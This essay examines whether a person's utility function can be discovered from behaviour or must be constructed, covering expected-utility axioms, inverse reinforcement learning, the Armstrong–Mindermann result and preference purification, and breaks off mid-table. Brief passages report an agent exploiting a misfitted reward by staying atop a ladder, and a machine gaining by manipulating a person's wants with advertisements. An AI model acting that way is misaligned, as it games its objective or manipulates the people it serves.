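# Discovering a Person's Utility Function or Constructing One That People Can Accept

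## What a utility function is, and two ways to obtain one

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes a person prefers. Economists use utility functions to model what people buy, philosophers use them to state what makes a choice rational, and engineers give computer systems something very similar as a goal. There are two ways to obtain a utility function that could guide a society or an AI system on people's behalf. People may already have one, in which case the task is to discover it, or they may have only conflicting preferences, from which someone would have to construct a function they can accept.

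An example shows how the two approaches differ. An office worker is ordering a snack for next week. She picks fruit when asked in the morning, but cake when asked in the afternoon about the same delivery. Someone who thinks she already has a utility function will want to know which choice shows her real preference, while someone who doubts it will ask what rule she would accept for handling such conflicts.

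### From preferences to numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to someone and ranks one thing against another. Until around 1900, most economists took utility to be a quantity of pleasure and derived preferences from it. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure the pleasure accurately and that social scientists should make do with rankings. Since then, economists have mostly started from preferences and used utility numbers to represent them.

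Numbers can represent a person's preferences over a finite set of options exactly when those preferences meet two conditions. *Completeness* means that, for any two options, she ranks one at least as high as the other. *Transitivity* means that if she ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, then she ranks C at least as high as A.

Critics of completeness point out that a person may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. If a preference is just what someone chooses, completeness holds automatically, because she has to choose something, but if it is a judgement, she may not have one. Critics of transitivity give the example of 1,000 cups of coffee, each containing one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker is indifferent at every step,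 yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay ten cents for each swap to a stamp she prefers, and after three swaps she will have her original stamp and thirty cents less.

Even a complete and transitive ranking determines only the order of the utilities, so averaging them makes no sense. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), one pair of outcomes has utilities 2 and 4, and another has 0 and 5. At even odds, the first pair averages 3 and the second 2.5. But changing the 5 to 10 keeps the same order and raises the second pair's average to 5, which is higher than the first pair's.

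Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, used lotteries to get numbers that show how far apart options are in a person's preferences. Suppose a traveller ranks Amsterdam below Bangkok and Bangkok below Cardiff. We offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the odds until she does not care which she gets. If that happens at a three-in-four chance of Cardiff, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her utility scale. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. That is also the lottery's *expected utility*, the sum of each prize's utility times its probability (¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1).

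This assumes that she ranks lotteries by expected utility, and von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out what it takes for that to be so. Her preferences over lotteries have to be complete and transitive, and they need two further properties:

- *Continuity*: if B ranks between A and C, there is some probability p at which she is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Many people say that no chance of death would be worth $10 to them, but they would cross a road to pick up a $10 note.
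- *Independence*: if B is at least as good as A, then mixing each of them with the same chance of some third thing C leaves B's lottery at least as good as A's.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a function u whose expected value ranks the lotteries just as the person does. The function is not quite unique, because any u′ = a·u + b with a positive a represents the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit record the same temperatures. For example, u′ = 4u + 1 gives Amsterdam 1, Bangkok 4 and Cardiff 5. The zero and the unit are free choices, and the preferences determine only how the gaps between outcomes compare. Two travellers can therefore share all the preferences above, including the one about the lottery, even if one would love to go to Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives.

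Maurice Allais published a case in 1953 in which many people violate independence, even though the axiom looks harmless. One ticket is drawn from a hundred. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 for certain, and the other pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Many people take the certain $2,400. In the second choice, one option pays $2,400 on 34 tickets and the other pays $2,500 on 33, with nothing otherwise, and many of the same people now take the chance of $2,500. If the utility of winning nothing is 0, the first choice implies 0.34·u($2,400) > 0.33·u($2,500), and the second implies the reverse. No utility function over these prizes fits both choices, yet many people who make them see nothing to correct.

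The snack order breaks something more basic than independence. Suppose the woman is not indifferent between fruit and cake, and would pay ten cents each time to change the order. Then u(fruit) has to be both greater and smaller than u(cake). A caterer who keeps a cake order open for five days can charge her for ten changes, leaving her a dollar poorer and still getting cake. However, the four conditions apply to preferences at one time, and her morning and afternoon preferences may each be consistent. One could also describe the options more finely, for example as "fruit, ordered in the morning". John Broome defends transitivity in a similar way, by arguing that if the context changes how a person sees an option, the context belongs in the option's description. Either way, the caterer still has to choose which snack to deliver.

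### Three uses of the term

Much confusion about utility functions comes from people using the same numbers for different purposes. Economists often want only to *describe choices*. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. The method of "revealed preference", which derives a ranking from observed choices, developed from this idea. A utility function used this way succeeds if it fits observed choices and predicts new ones. But fit alone is easy to achieve. A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, a forum post about the term's role in AI safety, points out that every program behaves as if it were maximising some utility function.

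Other writers mean a *measure of what is good for someone*. The woman's afternoon order of cake may be easy to predict and still be bad for her. Some philosophers hold that a person's well-being consists in getting what she prefers, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few of them defend this for every preference, and the versions with serious support are more refined.

A utility function can also be an *objective* that somebody gives a government agency or a machine to pursue. The reward function in machine learning is a close counterpart. It assigns a number to each state or action, and engineers train a system to accumulate as much reward as it can. An objective is an instruction, so it makes more sense to judge it by whether the results of pursuing it are acceptable than by whether it is true.

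Problems start when people take a utility function made for one purpose and use it for another. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or article. Many papers on these systems aim to show people the items they are most likely to engage with, and assume that these are the items people find most rewarding. This turns a prediction about engagement into a claim about benefit, and then into a target, without an argument for either step.

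Economics encourages this slide between description and prescription. Economists often use expected utility as a theory of how people do decide, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* treats it as a theory of how they should. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* notes that this double role is odd for a science, since chemists, for example, don't prescribe how benzene molecules should behave.

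### Discovery and construction

*Discovery* treats a person's utility function as an existing fact that a method can get right or wrong. The evidence may be her choices, her statements, or a forecast of what she would think after careful reflection. *Construction* builds a utility function by stated rules from preferences that do not by themselves determine one. For example, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong proposes synthesising a function from a person's many partial and conflicting preferences.

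A utility function that someone claims to have discovered fails if it misdescribes the person's preferences, for example by ranking fruit above cake when she prefers cake, or by giving a definite ranking when she has none. A constructed function fails if the people who hold it reject it after considering the reasons for it and its consequences. It does not have to match a ranking they already had.

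Neither failure implies the other. The woman might reject an accurate account of her tastes because it embarrasses her. She might also accept a rule that doesn't describe her past choices, such as fruit from Monday to Thursday and cake on Fridays. But construction still depends on discovery, because a rule for reconciling her preferences is of little use if the list of preferences is wrong.

How much of a person's utility function can be discovered depends partly on the gaps in her preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts these gaps by how many ways there are to fill them. If she has merely not thought about a question, there may be exactly one answer, which observation or introspection would reveal. In other cases, several answers are open to her and nothing yet determines which she will reach. Sometimes no answer is available, as when a person cannot say whether the death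 of one friend would be worse than the death of two acquaintances. Discovery suits the gaps with exactly one answer. Where several are open, anyone who reports one of them as a finding has chosen it, not discovered it.

Conflicts like the snack order probably divide in a similar way. Afternoon tiredness may distort her judgement, in which case fruit is the answer, or there may be nothing about her that favours the choice she makes at one hour over the other.

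A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* argues that a single utility function is a reasonable compromise for a person with inconsistent preferences, since nobody can fully satisfy those preferences anyway. The poster replies by asking in what sense a machine that copied his circular preferences exactly would be misaligned with him. That is a good question about a machine that only imitates, but it has less force for one that must act on someone's behalf, because next week's delivery cannot be both all fruit and all cake.

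### What it would mean to have one already

"Her real utility function" can mean at least three things, and a claim of discovery is hard to assess until someone says which.

A person's utility function can mean the function that *best fits her behaviour*. On this reading, there is nothing behind her choices to discover. Some economists hold that preferences describe patterns of choice and do not cause them. The function then depends on which choices are recorded. If the caterer has sixty morning orders for fruit and forty afternoon orders for cake, and the function ignores the time of day, the best fit ranks fruit first. If the counts were reversed, it would rank cake first. Behaviour also leaves open how well a person pursues what she wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that even a bias towards simpler models cannot rule out that people act against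 their own preferences.

It can also mean a function *represented in her mind*, in roughly the way that a chess program stores a formula for scoring positions. Philosophers who take preferences to be mental states point out that people have preferences about things they cannot choose, such as which lottery prize they win. But having preferences in the mind does not imply having a utility function there. The theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern shows only that a consistent person can be described as maximising expected utility, whatever goes on in her mind. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that theorems of this type cannot even be used to characterise what utilities are. Guala, in *Preferences*, rejects the choice between behaviour and mind. He takes preferences to be dispositions that depend on a person's beliefs and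 that quite different inner mechanisms could produce. If he is right, a person's preference between fruit and cake may result from hunger, habit and a resolution about sugar, without any stored ranking of the two.

Finally, it can mean the function she *would hold under ideal conditions*, with full information and enough time to think. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* hypothesizes that a given human's values would converge to some utility function, given appropriate time and resources for reflection. The post names this hypothesis after "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to give an AI the values that people would arrive at by such reflection. It distinguishes the hypothesis from the more modest claim that utility functions are often a useful model of people's current preferences. A person could have no utility function today and still arrive at one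 through reflection, and she could also reject, after an hour's thought, a function that fits her current choices well.

### Where moral facts come in

Metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about and whether any are true, does not by itself decide between discovery and construction. Three positions are relevant here. *Moral realism* is the view that some things are good or right whatever anyone thinks or wants. *Subjectivism* holds that what is valuable for a person depends on her own attitudes, either those she has or those she would have under better conditions. *Constructivism* holds that the correct values are the ones that a suitable procedure of reasoning or agreement would produce, and that there are no further facts about value for the result to match. A constructivist about morality need not favour constructing a utility function, since what the procedure would produce may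 be discoverable. People often group subjectivism and constructivism together as anti-realist.

Even if there are no moral facts, there may still be a utility function to discover, so people would not necessarily have to construct one. Wei Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* describes six positions, and on four of them there are no facts about what everyone should value. On the first of these four, there are still facts about the right way to turn emotions, drives and circular preferences into proper preferences, so a person's utility function can be discovered. On the second, there are no such facts, but each person's reflection settles down, so she can reasonably call what she ends up endorsing her real values, and these can be discovered too. On the third, reflection diverges, and where a person ends up may depend on the order in which she met the arguments, or on whether she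 drank a cup of coffee first. There is then nothing to discover, except in someone who is already rational, who can still call her utility function her real values because there are still facts about what is rational. On the fourth and most sceptical position, there are no facts about what is rational either.

A commenter on the same post suggests another variant, in which each person has her own correct values but typically does not converge on them exactly. She could then be wrong about her own values, even after reflection, in a world without a single universal moral fact.

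So the woman can have a real preference for fruit even if no snack is objectively better than another. If realism is true and fruit is objectively better for her, it still does not follow that she wants it. Her thinking might settle on one answer or change with the time of day and whether she has had coffee, depending largely on her psychology.

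## Inferring the utility function from a person's behaviour

If the woman in the office already has a real preference between fruit and cake, the obvious evidence for it is what she orders. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is a machine learning method for this kind of inference. It uses a person's behaviour to infer a reward function that could explain it, much as economists infer revealed preferences from choices.

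Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to obtain reward functions for machines that must act well in some domain. They also thought a reward function would often describe behaviour much more compactly than a list of what someone does in each situation. Engineers have since used the method to predict how vehicles will move and to guide self-driving cars on unfamiliar roads.

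How accurate the inferred reward function has to be depends on its use. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a machine that only imitates someone can do well with a reward function that misdescribes her intentions. The same reward function would be a failure if the aim were to discover what she wants.

### From orders to rewards

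The observer starts with the person's *policy*, a record of what she does, or how often she does it, in each situation. The observer also needs to know which actions are open to her, what each one leads to, and how much weight she gives to later rewards compared with immediate ones (the *discount rate*). The observer then assumes a *behavioural model*, a rule for how goals produce actions, and infers a reward function that would produce the observed policy if the model were true.

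The simplest behavioural model is that people always take the best action available. A single slip is enough to contradict it, so many researchers allow for noise. One common model is *noisy rationality*, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

P(action) = exp(β · Q(action)) / Σ exp(β · Q(alternative))

The sum runs over all the available actions. An action's value, Q, is the reward it brings now plus the discounted reward the person can expect afterwards if she acts well. The number β describes how reliably she chooses actions with higher value. At β = 0 she picks at random, and when β is large she almost always takes the best action.

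With two options, the formula implies that the odds of choosing cake over fruit are exp(β · (Q(cake) − Q(fruit))). If the woman orders fruit on 90 mornings out of 100, the odds are nine to one in favour of fruit, so with β = 1, Q(fruit) exceeds Q(cake) by ln 9, or about 2.2. The ten cake orders count as noise, which seems reasonable.

Now suppose she prefers fruit but orders cake on 90 afternoons out of 100, because tiredness misleads her nine times out of ten. The same calculation puts cake ahead by 2.2. Collecting another thousand orders would only make the wrong answer more precise, because the error always goes in the same direction.

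*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows how wrong the noisy-rationality model can be about someone before we draw the wrong conclusions from it. If we only want to know which actions are best for her, the model works as long as she takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. If we want to rank all her possible policies correctly, the model can have the wrong value of β but no other error. The tired woman takes the worse action most often, so she doesn't meet even the first, looser condition.

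The model can fit a person's behaviour well even when the inferred utility function is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the maximum-entropy model, a close relative of noisy rationality, can explain any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. The resulting reward function is well defined, but it need not be the person's own. For example, a woman who loves cake and a woman who orders it because tiredness misleads her can both order it 90 times in 100, and the model fits both exactly.

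A similar mistake happens when people choose something as a means and the model treats it as an end. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes an experiment by Paul Christiano and colleagues with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. People compared short clips of play, and a program fitted a reward function on the assumption that they preferred whichever clip contained more reward. The system that the researchers trained on this function went to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Van Roy explains that people's choices reflected where the climb would lead, but the fitted function rewarded the climb itself. Van Roy and Henrik Marklund have proposed a model that adds to each clip's score the value of the position in which it ends, so that a choice can reflect what people expect to come next. This model still relies on an assumption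 about how people choose, though a better one.

### When the model is right but the answer is not unique

Even if the noise is exactly as the model describes, many reward functions will fit the same behaviour. Suppose the woman walks to a café for her cake. One reward function gives her 10 for eating it and nothing for anything else. Another gives her the same 10, plus 4 for walking into the café and minus 4 for walking out, whatever she does inside. If she gives later rewards full weight, every possible outing has the same total under both functions, so we could not tell from her behaviour which one is hers.

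*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general result that behaviour determines the reward function only up to a *potential*, which assigns each situation an amount that a person gains on entering it and gives back on leaving, adjusted for discounting. Researchers can get a single answer by adopting a convention, such as setting the reward of one particular action to zero, but that answer then depends partly on the convention and isn't purely a finding about the person.

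Skalse and Abate show that this ambiguity does no harm if a machine uses the reward function in the environment where it learned it, but it can cause harm when something changes. Suppose the café has run out of cake, and the machine gives the next step's reward only 99% weight. Under the function with the extra 4, walking in and out again is worth 4 − 3.96 = 0.04, which is more than staying at the office. If the extra amount were 4,000, the pointless trip would be worth 40, four times as much as the cake. The woman's behaviour puts no limit on how large the extra amount could be.

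This is roughly why Skalse and Abate's theorem about discount rates is so pessimistic. For all three standard behavioural models, even an arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount rate can put the inferred reward function about half the maximum possible distance from the true one, or further. They prove the same for errors about the effects of actions. Errors about discounting are hard to avoid because the standard models assume people discount at a constant rate, and a large body of behavioural research suggests they don't.

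However, these are worst cases. In experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues that Skalse and Abate cite, wrong behavioural models produced large errors, but the errors shrank as the models improved. Watching someone in several environments also helps. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a proof that if actions have sufficiently different consequences across the environments, the learned reward function will carry over to new environments even when behaviour doesn't fully determine it.

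*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a guarantee for people who are slightly wrong about the goal, or noisier than the observer assumes. As long as a reward function close to the true one explains their behaviour, what the machine learns works in new settings about as well as the people themselves perform. This is more reassuring when the machine learns from a competent driver than when it learns from the woman at the office. If it chooses her snacks only about as well as she does, it may keep ordering cake on afternoons when she is tired.

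### Any goal fits any behaviour

All these results require knowing at least roughly how a person's goals turn into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what can be inferred without that knowledge. They divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* p, which maps a reward function to a policy. The planner includes all her skill, errors and biases. A planner-reward pair is *compatible* with her policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that someone with those goals and that way of acting on them would do exactly what she does.

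They then give the observer perfect knowledge of π. The observer knows what the person would do in every situation, including situations that never arise, so no further observation can help.

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. The proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Whether the woman wants fruit or wants the office to burn down, a planner that turns every goal into "fruit in the morning, cake in the afternoon" will account for her orders. Her behaviour rules out planners that could never produce it, but it doesn't rule out any reward function.

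Armstrong and Mindermann describe three absurd explanations of this kind, which they call degenerate. The *indifferent planner* follows π whatever the reward function is, and they pair it with a reward function that is zero everywhere. The *greedy planner* takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and its reward function gives 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else. The *anti-greedy planner* takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and its reward function gives −1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else. The table applies all three to the woman's orders and adds two explanations that a colleague might actually offer.

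| Explanation | What she wants | How she acts on it | What a machine serving that want orders in the afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Nothing | Follows a fixed routine | Either snack |
| Greedy planner | To order exactly what she orders | Takes the most rewarding action | Cake |
| Anti-greedy planner, reversed reward | To avoid ordering what she orders | Takes the least rewarding action | Fruit |
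| Afternoon tiredness | Fruit | Gets it right in the morning, wrong in the afternoon | Fruit |
| Misguided resolution | Cake | Gets it wrong in the morning, right in the afternoon | Cake |

All five predict the same orders. The misguided resolution is the tiredness explanation with both its planner and its reward function reversed. The reversed planner treats any R the way the original would treat −R, so the two reversals cancel and the behaviour stays the same. Noisy rationality has the same symmetry if β can be negative, because changing the sign of β and of every value leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

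To show what this ignorance could cost, Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about *regret*, the difference between the value of the best possible policy and the value of the one that a machine follows:

max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Regret(π′, R)

Here π is the machine's own policy. Whatever the machine does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the maximum that any policy could incur. In the snack order, suppose rewards range from −1 to 1. If the machine orders cake when fruit is worth 1 to her and cake is worth −1, its regret is 2, the maximum. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is at most 1, which is half the maximum, and no other policy has a lower worst case. The bound holds however unlikely the bad reward functions are, as long as her behaviour does not rule them out.

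The problem is worse if the machine can influence her. Suppose it shows her advertisements until she orders cake every day. She may be perfectly rational and now want cake, or she may still want fruit but have had her judgement overridden by the advertisements. Both explanations fit her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if the machine thinks there is even a small probability that the new want is genuine, it may expect to gain by changing her, because it can choose to give her a want that is very easy to satisfy.

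### Why simplicity does not settle it

The degenerate explanations look contrived, and scientists often reject contrived explanations, so perhaps we should choose the simplest planner-reward pair that fits the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object.

Their argument begins with the simplest compatible pair, whatever it is. Running its planner on its reward function gives π, and a few more instructions turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. For the indifferent planner, those instructions are in effect "ignore the goal and follow π". So every degenerate pair is at most slightly longer than the simplest pair.

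How much "slightly" is depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the tiredness explanation is the single symbol 0 and all its rivals take millions of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language *c-reasonable* if converting a compatible pair into a degenerate one, or into its reversal, never adds more than c to the length of the program. Nobody has an agreed definition of a reasonable language in general, so the parts of their case have different standing:

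- They prove without any condition on the language that every reward function fits every policy and that the three degenerate pairs fit. The regret bound, which they take from Everitt and colleagues, doesn't depend on the language either.
- They prove for c-reasonable languages that the degenerate pairs are within c of the minimum length, and that any compatible pair and its reversal are within c of each other. This matters only if c is small, and for that they rely on how short the conversions are in ordinary languages.
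- They argue, but do not prove, that the explanation people would find sensible is well above the minimum length. They label this a conjecture.

One of their arguments for the conjecture is that human bias is full of detail. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible planner would have to include the size of this effect for each person and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as a bias also vary between cultures, and even within one person. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational choice in the Allais problem, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, people have tried for a very long time to find a simple procedure for inferring sensible preferences from behaviour, and nobody has succeeded.

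These arguments don't prove the conjecture, though. The woman's behaviour comes from a brain and a lifetime of experience, so every program that generates it is probably long. If her brain contains something like a goal and something that interferes with it, the sensible explanation could be very long and still be the shortest of these programs. The degenerate pairs would then be a little longer, because the shortest way to write them would be to run the sensible explanation first. Armstrong and Mindermann can answer that a sensible explanation also implies how far she falls short of her goals in every situation, and that this extra information must add to its length unless there is a short way to derive it from her behaviour. Perhaps there is no short way, but the fact that nobody has found one is fairly weak evidence of that.

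Simplicity seems to help physicists find the real laws of nature, even though we could also "explain" everything that has ever happened with laws that do nothing and initial conditions that list every event. One might therefore worry that the argument proves too much. But physicists mostly want to predict, and the indifferent planner predicts the woman's orders perfectly. It is inadequate only for someone who wants to act on her behalf and has to know which part of the explanation represents what she wants.

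Even if the sensible explanation were the shortest, it might not be much more probable than its rivals. A standard way to favour simplicity halves an explanation's initial probability for each extra bit of program. A rival ten bits longer would start with about a thousandth of the sensible explanation's probability, but one two bits longer would start with a quarter. The theorem about reversals also doesn't establish whether the sensible explanation is shorter than the reversed one, so the reversed one could be the shortest.

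Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help. If we count running time as well as length, the indifferent planner does just as well as before, because it takes no longer to run than the policy itself. The greedy and anti-greedy planners aren't ruled out either if planners can read the program that computes the reward function. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three, but it still allows the woman to be an indifferent planner in the morning and a greedy one in the afternoon, which is no more sensible.

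### Complete behaviour, but nothing about the mind

Armstrong and Mindermann give the observer the woman's complete policy, which nobody will ever have. It covers what she would order after a nap, what she would pay to change the order, and what she would answer if someone asked which snack she really wants. Asking her does not by itself resolve the ambiguity, because her answer is one more action, and the indifferent planner can produce "I want fruit" as easily as an order for cake. Her answer is evidence about what she wants only if we assume that she knows and is being honest. Watching her in more environments reduces the ambiguity about potentials, but it need not reduce the ambiguity about how her behaviour divides into a planner and a reward.

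The observer knows nothing about how a person produces her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate what this leaves out with a poker game between Alice and Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat Alice's hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice may stay in because she wants the money and judges from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and stay in because his confidence convinces her that he has the better hand. The two goals are opposites in this hand, yet they lead to the same action. We might be able to tell them apart if we could see whether she estimates her chances from the cards and stays in when they are good, or estimates them from Bob's manner and stays in when they are bad.

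That works only if we know what the parts of the procedure stand for, and nobody has labelled the parts of a brain the way a programmer can label the parts of a program. Even knowing the complete program may not be enough. In the blog post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong describes an agent whose whole program is to press one button until someone outside presses a switch, and then change to another button. The agent might want to press the first button, in which case the switch interferes, or it might want to press whichever button the switch selects, and there is nothing else inside it to examine.

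A brain has far more structure than this agent, so evidence from inside the brain is likely to rule out some explanations. If the process behind the woman's afternoon orders also spoiled her arithmetic, that would support the tiredness explanation. But we would be assuming that whatever spoils arithmetic also spoils decisions about snacks.

### Adding assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions about what counts as a preference or a mistake *normative*, and these cannot be inferred from observation alone. Most replies to their result add a normative assumption, but they differ in where it comes from.

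Owain Evans and colleagues, for example, infer people's biases together with their preferences by choosing in advance which biases to look for. The snack orders show how much depends on that choice. Fruit is ahead by 2.2 in the morning and cake by 2.2 in the afternoon. If we allow a bias only in the afternoon, the morning orders are reliable, so she prefers fruit by 2.2 and tiredness pushes her towards cake by 4.4. If we allow a bias only in the morning, she prefers cake by 2.2 and a resolution pushes her towards fruit by 4.4. Both models fit the orders perfectly. If we allow a bias at both times, any preference fits, which is a simple case of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

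Researchers can try to learn from data how people err, instead of listing biases. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried learning the behavioural model and the reward function in two separate steps, and ran into considerable practical difficulties. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is already known and training a system to infer rewards directly from behaviour. Researchers could pay the woman for correct answers to a quiz, see how much worse she does in the afternoon, and apply the same correction to her choice of snacks. This is probably the most practical of the replies, and it uses data beyond what the theorem allows. But researchers have to supply the known rewards, which here means assuming that she wants the money. They also have to assume that she errs about cake in the same way as she errs in a quiz.

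People also change as they learn what they like. If the woman had never tried the office cake, her first few orders might be experiments. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on human error assumed a fixed policy, and studies how to infer the rewards of someone who is still learning. This is worth doing because it replaces a false assumption with a weaker one, but the inference still depends on an assumption.

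Another source is other people's judgement. We constantly judge what others want and when they have made a mistake, and we often agree. Since the theorem applies to us too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share normative assumptions we did not learn from observation alone. If all the woman's colleagues regard a decision she made while exhausted as a mistake, a machine could adopt their view. This seems a good way to handle clear cases, such as somebody who reaches for the salt and picks up the sugar. It helps less with the Allais choices, where people disagree about what the mistake is. Shared judgements can also be wrong about a particular person.

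Finally, we can look for assumptions so modest that few people would object to them. We might assume that the woman can be wrong about any particular snack, but not about how she wants a helper to treat her when her choices conflict. Armstrong's proposal begins with partial preferences, the comparisons that people make within their mental models. Modest assumptions can still have large effects. If we trust what she says about her life in general, we might give her a helper that never argues with her because she asked for one, even though she would be better off with one that did.

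### What is left for discovery

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's claim that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from what is. The comparison suits a machine's instructions better than it suits the woman's wants. Whether she wants fruit is an ordinary fact about her, even if it can't be determined from her orders alone. Two women could place identical orders for years, one wanting fruit but giving in when she is tired, the other wanting cake but talking herself out of it every morning. An observer could still be wrong about what either of them wants. So the theorem limits what an observer can learn from behaviour alone, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to learn.

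How much this problem limits discovery depends on what we mean by her real utility function. If we mean the function that best fits her behaviour, we have fixed the planner by definition. This largely removes the problem, but it also means that she cannot make a systematic mistake, so a machine that relies on the function cannot correct one. If we mean something in her mind, we need evidence about her mind and an assumption about which parts of it count as wanting. If we mean what she would want after careful reflection, someone who knew her complete policy could look up the answer, because the policy includes what she would say at the end of it. But we chose to trust her reflective judgement over what she wants when she is hungry at four o'clock, and we did not infer that choice from her behaviour.

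## Whether a true preference lies beneath inconsistent choices

Many economists think they know which of the woman's choices to trust. They assume that she has a consistent preference between fruit and cake, and that hunger, tiredness or inattention sometimes stops her from acting on it. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise this approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They call it *preference purification*, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. It aims to recover the consistent preference, or *latent preference*, that is supposed to lie beneath a person's inconsistent choices.

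### How economists purify preferences

When a person's choices conflict, an economist who purifies preferences labels some of them as mistakes, works out what the person would have chosen without errors of reasoning, and treats the result as what the person really prefers.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularized the idea with the example of a cafeteria. Customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent on the counter, so the cafeteria's director influences their choices however she arranges the food. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that she should choose the arrangement that makes customers better off by their own judgement. They count a decision as bad if a person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

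The customers' own judgement matters because it makes the policy look less paternalistic. A parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate overrides a real desire, and need not claim that the child has made a mistake. A director who moves the fruit forward can claim to be helping customers get what they themselves want. But that is true only if they have a latent preference for fruit that stays the same wherever the fruit is. If the preference changed with the display, she couldn't use it to choose a display.

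Other economists purify preferences with a formula. Han Bleichrodt, Jose-Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The doctor has the patient's answers to a survey about risky treatments, but no expected-utility function fits all of them. Bleichrodt and his colleagues propose describing the answers with *cumulative prospect theory*, a model in which people give probabilities too much or too little weight and count losses more heavily than gains. The doctor would use this model to estimate the patient's utilities, then choose a treatment using those utilities and the correct probabilities, without giving losses extra weight.

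Suppose full health has utility 1 and death has utility 0. The patient said that living with her disability would be as good as a 90% chance of a full cure and a 10% chance of death. Taken literally, her answer gives the disability a utility of 0.9. But if her other answers suggest that she treats a 90% chance as though it were 70%, the corrected utility is 0.7. An operation with an 80% chance of a cure and a 20% chance of death has an expected utility of 0.8, so the corrected utility implies that the doctor should operate, even though the patient's own answer implies that she would refuse. Operating is a good decision if she misjudged the odds, but a bad one if she understood them and was very afraid of dying.

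### Why inconsistency does not reveal the mistake

Infante and colleagues discuss three cases in which people's choices conflict and it is hard to say which choice is wrong. In the first, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler randomly assigned students to groups and asked one group to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave each student in another group a mug and asked whether they would sell it for each of the same sums. Students in both groups would leave with either a mug or money, but the median chooser valued the mug at $3.12 and the median seller at $7.12.

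The gap probably arises because losing something affects people more than gaining it. Having just received a mug hardly seems a good reason to value it more than twice as much. But we don't know whether the owners' $7.12 is too high or the non-owners' $3.12 is too low, and both could be wrong.

The woman's snack orders resemble the choices workers made in a field experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen. They offered workers a free snack, such as an apple or a Mars bar, for delivery a week later. Some workers chose after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, and the researchers varied the delivery time separately. For the same delivery time, workers were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon.

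The workers knew what apples and Mars bars taste like and could predict how hungry they would be next week, so the time of day when they made the choice seems irrelevant to what they should eat. But this doesn't make the after-lunch choice correct. Hunger might make people overestimate the pleasure of a Mars bar, or a full stomach might make them underestimate it.

The remaining case is a version of the Allais problem that the statistician Leonard Savage discussed in 1954. It involves two separate choices:

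| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
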